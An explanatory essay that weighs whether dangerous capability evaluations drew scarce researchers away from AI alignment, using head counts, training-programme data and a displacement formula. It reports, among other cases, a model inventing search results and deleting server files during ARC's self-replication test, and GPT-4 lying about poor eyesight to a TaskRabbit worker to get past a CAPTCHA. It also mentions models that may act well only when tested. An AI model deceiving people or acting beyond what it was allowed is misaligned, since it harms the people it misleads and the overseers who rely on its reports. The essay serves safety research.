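# Did dangerous capability evaluations draw scarce researchers away from AI alignment?

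## What are dangerous capability evaluations, and how do they differ from alignment research?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help build a weapon, break into computer systems or copy itself to new machines. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Both are part of AI safety, the field concerned with preventing large-scale harm from AI. From 2022 on, a growing share of people in the field worked on evaluations. Some of them argue that this was a mistake, because skilled researchers were scarce and would have done more good on alignment.

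### An early self-replication test

In early 2023 Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, was running a small team called ARC Evals at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. The team wanted to know whether a language model, the kind of text-predicting system behind ChatGPT, could replicate autonomously, meaning that it could keep itself running on a server, acquire money and computing power, and use them to run more copies of itself. Barnes chose this ability because it was a stage in many of the disasters the team thought plausible for the next few generations of models. A model that had spread across the internet would be hard to shut down.

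A language model on its own only produces text, so the team wrote a small program, called a scaffold, that turned the text into actions. The model could issue three commands: "delegate" started a fresh copy of the model with a subtask as its goal, "bash" ran code on the server, and "reasoning" only let the model write out intermediate steps. After each command, the scaffold returned the result and prompted the model for the next one.

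One task was to change the scaffold's own code so that the model would always see how much space remained in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at a time. The team tried this with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that was then among the most capable publicly available.

The attempt began sensibly. The copy in charge asked a helper copy to find where the code already dealt with the context window. The helper ran a text search, which found nothing, and saved the empty output to a notes file. It then opened the file to check the matches. Although the file was empty, the helper claimed to have found matches and wrote a summary of them, all invented. The copy in charge received this summary as its answer.

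The testers noted where the attempt failed and asked what it would take to get past that point. Barnes thought some extra training might stop the model from inventing search results. Other failures looked more basic. The model confused the server with the program running on it, lost track of what it was doing in long tasks, and occasionally deleted all the files on the server. The team could also judge how far the model was from success by correcting a few mistakes by hand and watching whether it carried on or failed in new ways.

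When a step might do damage in the real world, a person simulated the result. ARC Evals explained on its early home page that if the model tried to send an email, the message went to a researcher, who replied as the recipient might have. Barnes conceded that all this was expensive and partly subjective.

This finding no longer describes current AI. On a later set of 86 self-replication tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, scored 68%, according to TakeOverBench's *RepliBench* page. By May 2026, Barnes's organisation estimated that the best model it had measured succeeded 50% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about 16 hours, and probably on longer ones.

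The method has lasted better. Barnes described it in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, a 2024 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. Evaluators start from a story of how something very bad might happen, list what a model would have to do in it, and turn those activities into tasks they can run repeatedly. Each step loses some realism. For example, evaluators can't let a model pay actual criminals for server space. An ordinary benchmark is usually a fixed set of questions, often not aimed at a specific danger. Barnes had in mind something closer to a protocol, in which evaluators remove accidental failures on practice tasks, run the real tasks, and watch for signs that the measurement has gone wrong.

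### What a model can do and what it tends to do

In the 2023 test, text-davinci-003 never refused. Barnes's team judged the model safe only because it could not do the task, so they did not need to assume it was well behaved. A propensity evaluation instead tests what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users or resists being shut down.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) set out this distinction in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, calling tests of propensity "alignment evaluations". They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, manipulation, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it is misaligned. A developer can apply that rule without knowing anything about the model's tendencies. But once a model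 has those abilities, the developer needs some other reason to think it safe.

Shevlane and colleagues expected propensity to be harder to test than capability. A model's statement that it has no objection to being shut down is weak evidence about what it would do with a genuine chance to prevent a shutdown. A model that can tell a test from real use might also behave well only in the test. Capability tests can mislead too, mostly by failing to reveal capabilities a model has. GPT-3 had been around for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance.

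### What alignment researchers do

Alignment research, in the sense that matters here, takes in training methods, interpretability and theory.

The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. Developers train a separate "reward model" to predict these preferences, then adjust the original model until its answers score highly. This makes chatbots much better at following instructions. Its obvious weakness is that people can only reward what they can judge.

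Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, to explain or predict its behaviour. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues searched a language model's internal activity for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones. They relied on the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, rather than on labelled answers. Shevlane and colleagues cite this work as a step towards detecting when a model's output does not match its knowledge, which could be a sign of deception.

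One example of theoretical alignment research is "eliciting latent knowledge", a problem that Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, posed with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu in December 2021. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief could tamper with a camera so that the diamond still appears on the screen. When asked whether the diamond is there, the system might report what its own internal calculations imply, or it might report what a person watching the screen would believe. The two answers agree in every case that people can check, so training on those cases does not determine which kind the system will give. A theorist proposes a training procedure that should produce the honest kind, then looks for a counterexample, largely on paper.

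Dangerous capability evaluations measure how dangerous a model is without changing it, while alignment research tries to make models less dangerous, or at least to understand them well enough that someone can. When an evaluation produces worrying results, Shevlane and colleagues recommend that the developer study why the problem arose, change the training methods, or settle for a weaker model. The first two responses require alignment research in addition to the evaluation.

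The two fields overlap in places. Shevlane and colleagues want evaluators to eventually examine models' internals as well as their behaviour, which is interpretability work. A researcher who builds tests for deception could be counted as an evaluator or as an alignment researcher, so any head count depends on how such researchers are classified.

### The evaluation groups

ARC was founded in April 2021 to do theoretical alignment work like the diamond-and-camera problem. Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to start ARC Evals there. The project described itself as "largely siloed" from the rest of ARC, so the first well-known evaluation team developed within an alignment organisation but did little of its theoretical work.

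The team's first prominent job was to test OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release, and it published a note on the results in March 2023. The versions it tested did not seem able to replicate autonomously. But in one supervised exercise, GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) by hiring a worker on the gig-work site TaskRabbit and claiming to have poor eyesight. In December 2023 the team left ARC and became an independent non-profit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

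Two other groups started in 2023. Apollo Research, in London, concentrated on deceptive behaviour in models, and much of its work therefore concerns propensity. The British government founded the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025 (UK AISI).

By then, the AI companies were building their own tests. At Google DeepMind, Mary Phuong led work on manipulation that included a game in which a model must get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. OpenAI and its outside testers checked whether GPT-4 could help with cyberattacks or buy certain chemicals.

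METR has since widened its research to include whether AI agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. Someone who joined in 2023 to measure capabilities may be doing rather different work today.

### If-then commitments

Measuring a model's dangerous capabilities is of little use unless somebody acts on the results. The plan for making AI developers act was the if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to add a safeguard, or to stop, if a test shows that a model has reached a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

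The "if" is a tripwire, which in Karnofsky's example is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then release the model only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither release nor keep the model until it can. Karnofsky saw this as a compromise between people who expect such models soon and people who doubt they will ever come, because the doubters would be agreeing to little more than running the tests.

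This works only if testers can tell whether a model has reached the tripwire. Ideally, testers would give novices some money, basic equipment and the model, and check whether the novices built the weapon more often than a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers mostly use much easier tests, such as questions about biology. They reason that a model that does badly on these could not stand in for an expert adviser. The tests can therefore offer reassurance when a model scores poorly, but they can't show whether a high-scoring model has reached the tripwire.

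Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) reported that by February 2026 its models were passing most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Stronger models were also released before such studies finished.

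Anthropic still credits the policy with pushing it to build better safeguards, but it has rewritten the policy. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it publishes nonbinding safety goals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read the change as more or less giving up on hard commitments. People who went into evaluations in 2023 were therefore counting partly on a mechanism that Anthropic, its first adopter, has since loosened.

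### Opportunity cost and counterfactuals

Whether that bet was good depends on what else those people could have done. The opportunity cost of putting a person or money to one use is the value of the best alternative use. The counterfactual is what would have happened otherwise, which here means the work an evaluator would have done if the evaluation job had not existed.

Suppose an evaluation group hires an interpretability researcher and a bank's security engineer, both of whom would otherwise have stayed in their jobs. The group gains two evaluators, but alignment research loses at most one researcher, and less than that if the interpretability team finds a good replacement. This loss is usually called displacement, meaning alignment work that was not done because the person who would have done it worked on evaluations. A field with a few dozen evaluators could therefore have more displacement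 than one with hundreds.

Skill matters as well as intention, since the engineer might have wanted to work on alignment but been bad at it. Fungibility, a term from economics, here means the degree to which someone who is good at one kind of work can do another equally well. If evaluators and alignment researchers are highly fungible, every evaluator is a possible alignment researcher, but if they are not, closing the evaluation groups would have freed many people and produced rather little alignment research.

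## What exactly does the opportunity-cost argument claim?

The argument that evaluation groups took researchers away from alignment has five premises:

1. Evaluation groups hired people with machine-learning skill.
2. Such people are scarce.
3. Many of them would otherwise have done alignment research, and done it well.
4. Nobody equally good took the places they left empty.
5. Their alignment work would have been worth more than their evaluation work.

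The first four premises are empirical, but some are much easier to check than others. Staff pages and CVs show whom the groups hired. Nobody can observe what those people would have done if the groups had not existed, or who replaced them elsewhere, so the evidence on those questions has to be indirect, such as their earlier jobs. The word "well" in the third premise also requires a judgement about what good alignment research looks like, and alignment researchers disagree about that.

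The fifth premise is a value judgement. It depends partly on facts, such as whether developers change their plans after a bad test result, but people who agreed on those facts could still disagree about how to weigh a small chance of solving alignment against a better chance of delaying the danger. The two kinds of work also aren't fully separate. Barnes hoped in 2023 that evaluations might give other people something like a year with very capable models in which to do alignment research.

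Scarcity matters mainly because it supports the fourth premise. If plenty of people could do alignment research, a team that lost a candidate to METR would hire the next one on its list. In 2023 the field looked short of people. OpenAI's team for aligning systems too capable for people to supervise directly had about seven members. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers in the world, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working to make machine learning more capable. Losing a dozen researchers would hurt a field that small. But a field can also be small because few employers offer jobs in it, in which case it is short of money or managers rather than researchers.

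The third premise also depends on how broadly one defines alignment research. Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett, in *PSA* (2026), counted only people trying directly to work out how to align superintelligent AI, which left the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered academics and independent researchers. They classed most other work in the field, including capability evaluations, as indirect. By that standard, so few people are alignment researchers that hardly any evaluator would otherwise have been one.

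A reply under *PSA* estimated that a few hundred people work directly on alignment, counting research on honesty, interpretability and supervision in existing models. It also suggested that building deliberately misaligned models and studying them might be one of the best ways to work on alignment. Some evaluators already do something close to this, so anyone who accepts this broad definition of alignment work should count them as never having left the field.

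### Who has made the argument

The argument appears mostly in forum comments and in asides in essays on other topics. The five premises are a reconstruction from those remarks, and none of the people who made the remarks stated all five.

The bluntest version of the argument is a comment on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community debates. It appeared in a discussion of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. The commenter wrote that measuring capabilities is "a distraction at best" for anyone who wants superintelligent AI to turn out aligned. They argued that someone else will make the benchmark anyway, so people excited about alignment should leave it to capabilities researchers and do something more useful. They suggested looking for a way to generate training data with some guarantee that the behaviour in it is good.

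This comment clearly states the fifth premise. It also claims that the measuring would get done without alignment researchers. After objections, the commenter restricted the claim to benchmarks that AI companies have some reason to optimise for. That would include a test of how well a model does AI research, but arguably not a test of whether it can help build a bioweapon, and the commenter accepted that the second case was in dispute. So the comment covers only some dangerous capability evaluations.

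A second statement comes from a defender of benchmarks in the LessWrong thread *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic*. This participant argued that benchmarks greatly improve everyone's understanding of AI while barely helping developers, but conceded that for someone interested in safety, building them is "probably not the most effective thing you could be doing". The concession leaves open what would be more effective.

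*Measuring is not enough anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who wrote one of the tasks in METR's test suite, makes a regretful version of the argument. The author calls the people in charge of measuring general capabilities highly competent and wants to make sure their talent "is not wasted". But the essay asks evaluation groups to shift effort towards tests based on a view of how AI development should go, such as tests of how easily people can monitor a model, rather than asking these people to join alignment teams.

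Nguyen and Barnett's post contains the starkest description of how few people work on alignment. They explicitly declined to call this a mistake, and added that neither of them works on alignment.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the strongest claim about the movement of people. In a comment on Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post about Anthropic's rewritten safety policy, he called the turn to evaluations and if-then commitments "the single decision that most affected talent allocation" in AI safety. Barnes disputed how much experienced technical talent METR had absorbed. But the work Habryka thought the field had given up was mostly political, and he rated technical safety research among the less valuable things to do at the margin, which comes close to denying the fifth premise.

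Nobody in these exchanges estimated how much alignment research went undone.

### The argument as a formula

Three quantities are enough for a first estimate:

- *s* is the share of evaluators who would otherwise have done alignment research.
- *q* is how much they would have produced there, relative to an average alignment researcher.
- *b* is the share of the places they left empty that someone as good has filled.

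One person working on evaluations for a year then displaces this many years of an average alignment researcher's work:

**displacement = s × q × (1 − b)**

Two examples with invented numbers show how widely the answer can vary. In the low case, *s* is 0.2, *q* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.3. Out of 100 evaluators, 20 would have gone into alignment and done the work of 14 average researchers. Replacements do 30% of that work, so alignment loses the work of about 10 researchers, or 0.10 researcher-years per evaluator-year. In the high case, *s* is 0.8, *q* is 1 and *b* is 0.1. Out of 100 evaluators, 80 would have gone into alignment and done the work of 80 average researchers. Replacements do 10% of that work, so alignment loses the work of 72 researchers, or 0.72 researcher-years per evaluator-year.

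If the other evaluators would have done nothing of value, evaluation produces a net benefit only when a year of it is worth more than this same fraction of a year of alignment research. The threshold is about a tenth in the low case and nearly three-quarters in the high case.

The forum arguments tend to miss that evaluation groups can be a good use of people even if the fifth premise is true. Suppose a year of alignment work is worth nine times a year of evaluation. The premise then holds for a typical evaluator who could have done alignment, but in the low case the groups are still a good use of people because 80 of the 100 were never going to work on alignment. The complaint would be fair for the other 20, whose break-even ratio is *q* × (1 − *b*), or 0.49, far above the one-ninth relative value of evaluation. The sensible remedy would be for evaluation groups to stop recruiting from alignment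 and otherwise continue their work.

Each of the three quantities is easy to misread. A replacement should count towards *b* only if alignment does not lose that person from somewhere else. If an interpretability team replaces a departed researcher with someone from another alignment team, the vacancy has only moved to that other team. Replacements who are half as good restore half the output, but the simple formula leaves this out, so it is better to think of *b* as the share of lost output that replacements restore.

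Because *q* is an average, it can hide large differences between researchers. In a comment under *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, one participant guessed that even among very sharp technical researchers, the most impactful might have 10,000 times the impact of the least. A far smaller spread would still matter. Suppose that of the 20 would-be alignment researchers in the low case, 19 would have done half as much as an average researcher and one would have done 20 times as much. The average *q* is then about 1.5 instead of 0.7, and that one person accounts for two-thirds of the total output. That person is also the hardest to replace. If replacements restore 30% of the others' output and none of that person's, displacement is about 0.27 per evaluator-year, nearly three times the original figure, even though the head count is the same.

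As for *s*, someone who hoped to work on alignment but would have failed to find a post there adds nothing to it.

The value of evaluation work also depends on what would have happened without it. If an AI company would have built a given test anyway, an outside group that builds it has added little, however useful the test is. *What's the deal with evals*, a short LessWrong post sceptical of funders' enthusiasm for evaluations, puts it this way: "never ask a philanthropist for something capitalism gives you for free". Its author wanted a strong case, for each evaluation, that companies would not have produced it themselves. An outside group that repeats a company's test can still add something, because it may publish results that the company would have kept private. One participant in the thread on capability benchmarks defended public benchmarks for roughly that reason.

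Whether the field should have had evaluation groups at all is a separate question from whether it should have had so many evaluators. The first few people to test models for a dangerous ability may find out most of what matters, leaving little for the fiftieth to add. Someone could therefore think founding METR was an excellent idea and still think the last hundred people to enter evaluations should have gone elsewhere. The formula works for either question, provided it uses the value of a year of evaluation by the people in question, not an average over all evaluators.

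### Other work forgone, and people brought in

The assumption that the remaining evaluators would have done nothing of value is obviously too harsh on them. The bank's security engineer would have protected people's savings, and others might have gone into policy or biosecurity. Evaluations may also have brought people into alignment who would not have come otherwise. Adding both gives:

**break-even ratio = s × q × (1 − b) + w − r**

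Here *w* is the value of other useful work given up per evaluator-year, measured in years of average alignment research. The last term, *r*, is the number of alignment-researcher-years that each evaluator-year brings in.

Suppose that evaluators who would not have done alignment work would have done other work worth a quarter as much per year as alignment work, after allowing for replacements. Suppose also that every ten evaluator-years bring one researcher-year into alignment. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented.

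| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment work displaced | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Other useful work forgone (*w*) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Alignment work brought in (*r*) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Break-even ratio | 0.20 | 0.67 |

In the low case, the other work forgone is twice as large as the alignment work displaced, and the recruits offset the displacement almost exactly. Alignment ends up with about as many researcher-years as it would have had without the evaluation groups, and the work lost is work that people would have done at banks, policy institutes and other employers. In the high case, counting the other work forgone and the recruits changes little.

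Harry Mayne's *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* includes a version of the recruitment point. Mayne worries that poor evaluations exaggerate some threats, so that people and money go to the wrong problems. But Mayne also sets out the counterargument that frightening demonstrations attract so much new talent and funding that the field benefits overall, even if some of it is badly directed. In the formula, *r* should include only the new talent and funding that reaches alignment. An alarming test result may well persuade a student to go into AI safety, but the student may then join an evaluation group.

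The loss to alignment can also come sooner than the gain. A researcher who leaves the field stops contributing immediately, while a student inspired by an evaluation may need years of training. Anyone who expects dangerous AI soon should therefore give the recruits less weight, perhaps much less.

### Four other complaints about evaluations

Critics of evaluations often make several complaints together. Four are easy to confuse with the opportunity-cost argument, but each could be true even if no evaluator had ever considered working on alignment.

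One criticism is that evaluations do not work. In *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, Richard Ngo (2024), who had worked at OpenAI, worried that much of the work followed the pattern "Something must be done. This is something. Therefore this must be done." He judged proposals for evaluations against four criteria and often saw proposals that failed all four. The first was whether anyone could rigorously measure what the evaluation was meant to measure. A laboratory test can settle some questions about a model, but the model's effect on the economy or on science depends on too much outside the laboratory.

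If Ngo is right about a given evaluation, its value is close to zero, and drawing even a little research effort away from alignment to work on it does more harm than good. But the opportunity-cost argument doesn't depend on Ngo being right, because even a rigorous and useful evaluation could be a poor use of a researcher who would otherwise have made a breakthrough in interpretability. Ngo also presented the thread as raising concerns, not as a confident conclusion.

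Another complaint is that evaluations speed up AI progress. *What's the deal with evals* says AI companies treat every new test as a challenge to raise another score. *Measuring is not enough anymore* focuses on investors. Its main example is METR's time-horizon graph, which plots the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. In January 2026, partners at Sequoia, a prominent venture capital firm, cited the graph as evidence that long-running AI agents were the exponential trend to bet on. The essay compares this use of the graph to the way chip companies treated Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, as a pace they had to match.

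A commenter on the essay objected that METR published the graph only in March 2025, after several of the models on it had come out, and that the trend reflects what computing power can do, not what anyone believes. The publication date shows that the graph did not cause the early part of the trend, but it is little evidence about investment since then. If the essay's complaint is right, an evaluation might do more harm than good, and hiring evaluators would then be harmful even if they would otherwise have been idle.

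Accusing evaluations of speeding up AI is awkward for the opportunity-cost argument, because alignment research faces the same accusation. In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI over the previous decade. One example is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a model browse the web. Several researchers joined it for alignment reasons, partly because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with techniques from earlier work on learning from human feedback. Paul Christiano, who led some of that earlier work, thinks the feedback training mattered much less to ChatGPT's effect than Ngo's account suggests.

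Ngo is not confident that faster progress has been bad for the world. But someone who thinks it has been cannot assume that a year of alignment work has a large positive value, because that depends on the kind of work. Losing a theorist who might have worked on the diamond-and-camera problem is different from losing an engineer who might have made chatbots more pleasant to use, and the second could conceivably be no loss.

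The complaint about credibility is that evaluators make AI companies look more responsible than they are. A participant in the thread on capability benchmarks said that Connor Leahy, co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, had compared evaluators to the cancer researchers whom tobacco companies used to spread doubt about whether cigarettes cause cancer. Another participant found such comparisons irritating, saying there was far more evidence against tobacco than for AI risk. Any harm from misplaced trust in the companies would come from how they use the evaluators' reputation, so it would be just as great if no evaluator had been drawn away from alignment research.

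The final complaint is that evaluations displaced political advocacy. This is the main subject of Habryka's comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Habryka thought that from 2023 the field should have told policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast, and pressed for measures to slow it immediately, such as limits on the computing power used for training. An adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, in an essay against evaluation regimes, also wants people and money moved from evaluations to campaigning. One reply to Habryka was that politicians had shown even less interest in slowing AI immediately than in rules that depend on test results.

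This is also an opportunity-cost argument, but the lost opportunity is advocacy rather than alignment research. It concerns people who are better at persuading and organising than at machine learning. In the formula, lost advocacy belongs in *w*, with the other useful work forgone. The same year of someone's time could not have gone to both alignment research and lobbying, so the more evaluators would have become campaigners, the lower *s* must be.

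## How much of the field works on evaluations?

In September 2025 about one in six technical AI safety researchers worked at an organisation specialising in evaluations, according to the most detailed public head count. Slightly more worked at organisations classed as interpretability groups, and far fewer worked on theory. All these figures depend on how the person counting categorised people.

### Counting by employer

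That head count covers 70 organisations doing technical AI safety research, found partly with an AI search tool. Its compiler visited their websites to estimate how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked at each, counting two half-time workers as one. The total for organisations still active was 620. The compiler had earlier estimated about 300 for 2022.

Three organisations are labelled "evals": UK AISI with 50 people, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. Together they make up 16% of the total. The organisations under "interpretability" have about 122 people. Those under theory or "agent foundations", the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, have about a dozen people. Four of them are at the Alignment Research Center, where METR began.

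Each organisation gets only one label, so the evaluations total leaves out everyone who tests models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All 40 people listed for Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although Anthropic also tests its models for dangerous capabilities. Without them, interpretability would have 82 people, fewer than evaluations. Google DeepMind's 30 people are under "miscellaneous" and OpenAI's 15 are under "LLM safety".

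Counting all 50 UK AISI researchers as evaluators overstates how many work on evaluations. Some work on mathematical guarantees for alignment methods, and others on AI control, which means getting useful work out of AI systems that might be trying to undermine their users.

If a third of the 85 people at the three companies are really evaluators, the total rises to about 128, or 21% of the field. If the companies have no evaluators and half of UK AISI's 50 people do other work, it falls to 75, or 12%. The third and the half are both guesses. The miscellaneous label adds more uncertainty because it covers about 210 people, a third of the field, including the staff of training programmes and shared offices. It also counts Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

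The count leaves out many people who don't work at AI safety organisations, such as a university researcher who splits the week between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. One academic safety researcher objected, and the compiler agreed, that it measures the staff of organisations that call themselves AI safety groups and so greatly underestimates the number of people doing the work. Adding academics would raise the total, but it could raise or lower the share working on evaluations, because universities produce a lot of both benchmarks and interpretability research.

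Some evaluators are also in a separate list of non-technical organisations. That list includes the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but an employee there pointed out that one of its most relevant teams mainly does technical evaluation and benchmarking.

The founding dates support the critics' case somewhat better than the overall share does. Organisations founded since the start of 2023 have about 240 people, and 100 of them, or about two in five, are at the three evaluation groups. But all three groups were founded in 2023. None of the 20 organisations founded in 2024 and 2025 is labelled as an evaluations group, and more than half of their staff are at interpretability groups. The rush to found evaluation groups seems to have lasted about a year, although the groups kept hiring after that.

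### Counting by research topic

A review of technical AI safety research over the year to November 2025 sorted papers and people by research agenda instead of giving each employer a single label, so it could count someone working on evaluations at Google DeepMind under evaluations. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each agenda and used only public information, so their estimates are wide.

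| Line of work | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|
| Capability evaluations in general | 100 or more |
| Evaluations of autonomy | 10–50 |
| Evaluations of biological and chemical weapons capabilities | 10–50 |
| Evaluations of self-replication | 10–20 |
| Reverse engineering of neural networks | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding (splitting a model's internal activity into simpler features) | 50–100 |
| Each line of theory | mostly 1–10 |
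| Further training to improve models' behaviour | more than 500 |

The review's 12 evaluation topics overlap, so adding up their estimates doesn't give the number of people working on evaluations. METR and Beth Barnes appear under both general capability and autonomy evaluations, and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind appears under three evaluation topics. Adding the lowest estimate for each topic gives 361 people, more than half of the 620 in the September count, so the sum must count some people several times.

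Adding up the review's 14 interpretability topics in the same faulty way gives 384. If double counting is about equally common in both areas, evaluations and interpretability are similar in size, as the count by employer also suggests. The review also lists similar numbers of papers and posts for the two areas, with about 180 entries under evaluations and 200 under interpretability, compared with about 65 under theory, though a paper can appear more than once here too.

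Many of these evaluations do not test for dangerous capabilities. The 12 topics include deception and scheming, where researchers mostly test what a model tends to do, and a large "red-teaming" category, where they attack models or provoke bad behaviour. Even the general capability category includes some tests of tendencies. The number of people doing dangerous capability evaluations in the strict sense is therefore smaller, perhaps much smaller, than the number the field calls evaluators.

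The last row of the table is the biggest obstacle to giving a single percentage. The compilers estimated that more than 500 people, "in some sense", work on improving models' behaviour through further training, mostly in the AI companies' ordinary product teams. Many of them presumably don't think of themselves as safety researchers, but alignment research as defined here includes training methods. Adding 500 such people to the 620 in the September count, ignoring any overlap, would lower the share at the three evaluation groups from 16% to about 9%.

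Few people work on alignment theory by any count. The review estimates one to ten people for most of its theoretical agendas, and three for the "learning-theoretic agenda", an attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI. It gives no estimate for agent foundations as a whole. Losing even two or three people to evaluations could therefore end a line of research while barely changing the field-wide percentages.

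### What new researchers work on

Training programmes give an earlier sign of where the field is heading. The best records come from MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for a project of about ten weeks. In its summer 2023 cohort of 60, a third of the final projects were evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do, and a fifth were mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network. On its own, that cohort could have suggested that evaluations were coming to dominate the field.

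The next cohort, in winter 2023–24, had quite a different mix, with 44% of the research on interpretability of all kinds, 18% on evaluations and demonstrations, and 17% on control and oversight, which includes ways to supervise models on tasks that people cannot easily check. Mechanistic interpretability alone accounted for 37% of the closing talks. The MATS organisers now worried about having too much of it and planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance".

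They said they wanted more evaluations, oversight and control. For summer 2024, however, they aimed for 35% interpretability, 27% control and oversight, and 17% evaluations and demonstrations. The share lost by interpretability would go to control and oversight, and the evaluation share would hardly change.

Such swings are weak evidence of what newcomers wanted to do, because MATS chose its mentors first and then chose trainees to suit them. In the winter cohort, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, supervised 10 of the 63 trainees, so one mentor's decision to take part could move the interpretability share by 16 percentage points. The organisers estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers and worried that a programme of about 60 might steer it by accident.

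MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors in the programme, up from 60 and 15 three years earlier. MATS (2026) counted about 2,200 applicants for the fellowships.

The best evidence on that cohort's topics is MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, an analysis of which applicants the mentors preferred. It sorts 34 "streams", each a group of fellows and mentors with a shared research agenda, by topic. Thirteen were on control and oversight, 11 on dangerous capability evaluations and eight on interpretability, with one stream counted under both interpretability and control. About 700 people applied to at least one evaluation stream, compared with about 600 for interpretability.

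Eleven of the 34 streams is again about a third, but this probably overstates how much of the cohort worked on evaluations. The analysis covers only streams doing experimental work, which leaves out pure theory and policy, and it excludes Nanda's interpretability fellows because he selects them separately. MATS also notes that three of the 11 evaluation streams were borderline, including one that combined biological risk, security and safeguards. Without those three, the share would be 24%. Streams also differ in size, so the share of fellows working on evaluations may differ from the share of streams.

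Even this rough split is hard to make for the following cohort, in autumn 2026, because MATS groups experimental work on evaluations, interpretability, control and oversight into one track. It defines the track by its methods and describes it as its largest. In one stream, a fellow might switch from evaluations to alignment research, since the stream covers both tests for dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry and materials science and the monitoring and oversight of models that work with automated laboratories.

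A ten-week project also doesn't determine what a trainee works on later. MATS reports that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security, but does not break this down by topic. When the organisers asked 23 trainees in the winter 2023–24 cohort which employers they wanted to meet at a careers fair, the three most popular were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. UK AISI and METR ranked lower, although trainees who went to one of the companies might have joined its evaluation team.

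### The claim that almost nobody works on alignment

Nguyen and Barnett gave the most pessimistic estimate of how many people work on alignment in a post published on 12 June 2026. Its original title said that almost nobody was working on alignment. They later called that title "unnecessarily provocative" and changed it to say that almost nobody was "directly working on superintelligent alignment". They had written the post quickly after talking to someone who assumed that a large part of the safety community was trying to work out how to align superintelligent AI.

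Nguyen and Barnett listed the places they knew of but did not count the researchers. Their list included a group called Sequent, announced the day before, and ended with two question marks. The September 2025 count gives some idea of the number. Its dozen theorists do the kind of work Nguyen and Barnett had in mind, and parts of Google DeepMind and some independent researchers would add to that. Even if the true number were 50, it would be only about 8% of the field.

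Evaluators account for only a small part of that gap. *PSA* lists capability evaluations first among the kinds of indirect work, but it also lists risk assessment, control, policy, general AI science, the study of misalignment and demonstrations. If 50 of the 620 technical researchers work directly on aligning superintelligence, 570 do not, and only 100 of those 570 are at the three evaluation groups. Someone who thinks the field has abandoned alignment in this narrow sense has at least as much reason to worry about the other 470.

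Several people replied that the list had missed CORAL, Geodesic Research, Softmax and AE Studio, as well as teams inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The small groups add few people, since the September count has two at CORAL, three at Softmax and four at Geodesic. The company teams could add many more, depending on whether work on current models counts.

In the replies, participants disagreed mainly about what counts as alignment research. One asked why an ambitious and speculative form of interpretability should count when work that builds on current interpretability methods did not. Another found it odd to include Google DeepMind's research on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right. Debate produces a training signal, and that participant thought it would not keep working for AI of unlimited ability.

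A third participant tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind the narrow definition. Methods that work on today's models may not work on superintelligent ones, and researchers who try to align today's models will naturally prefer methods that work only because those models are weak. People who accept this argument will count a few dozen alignment researchers, while those who reject it can reasonably accept the earlier estimate of a few hundred, which is more than the number of evaluators.

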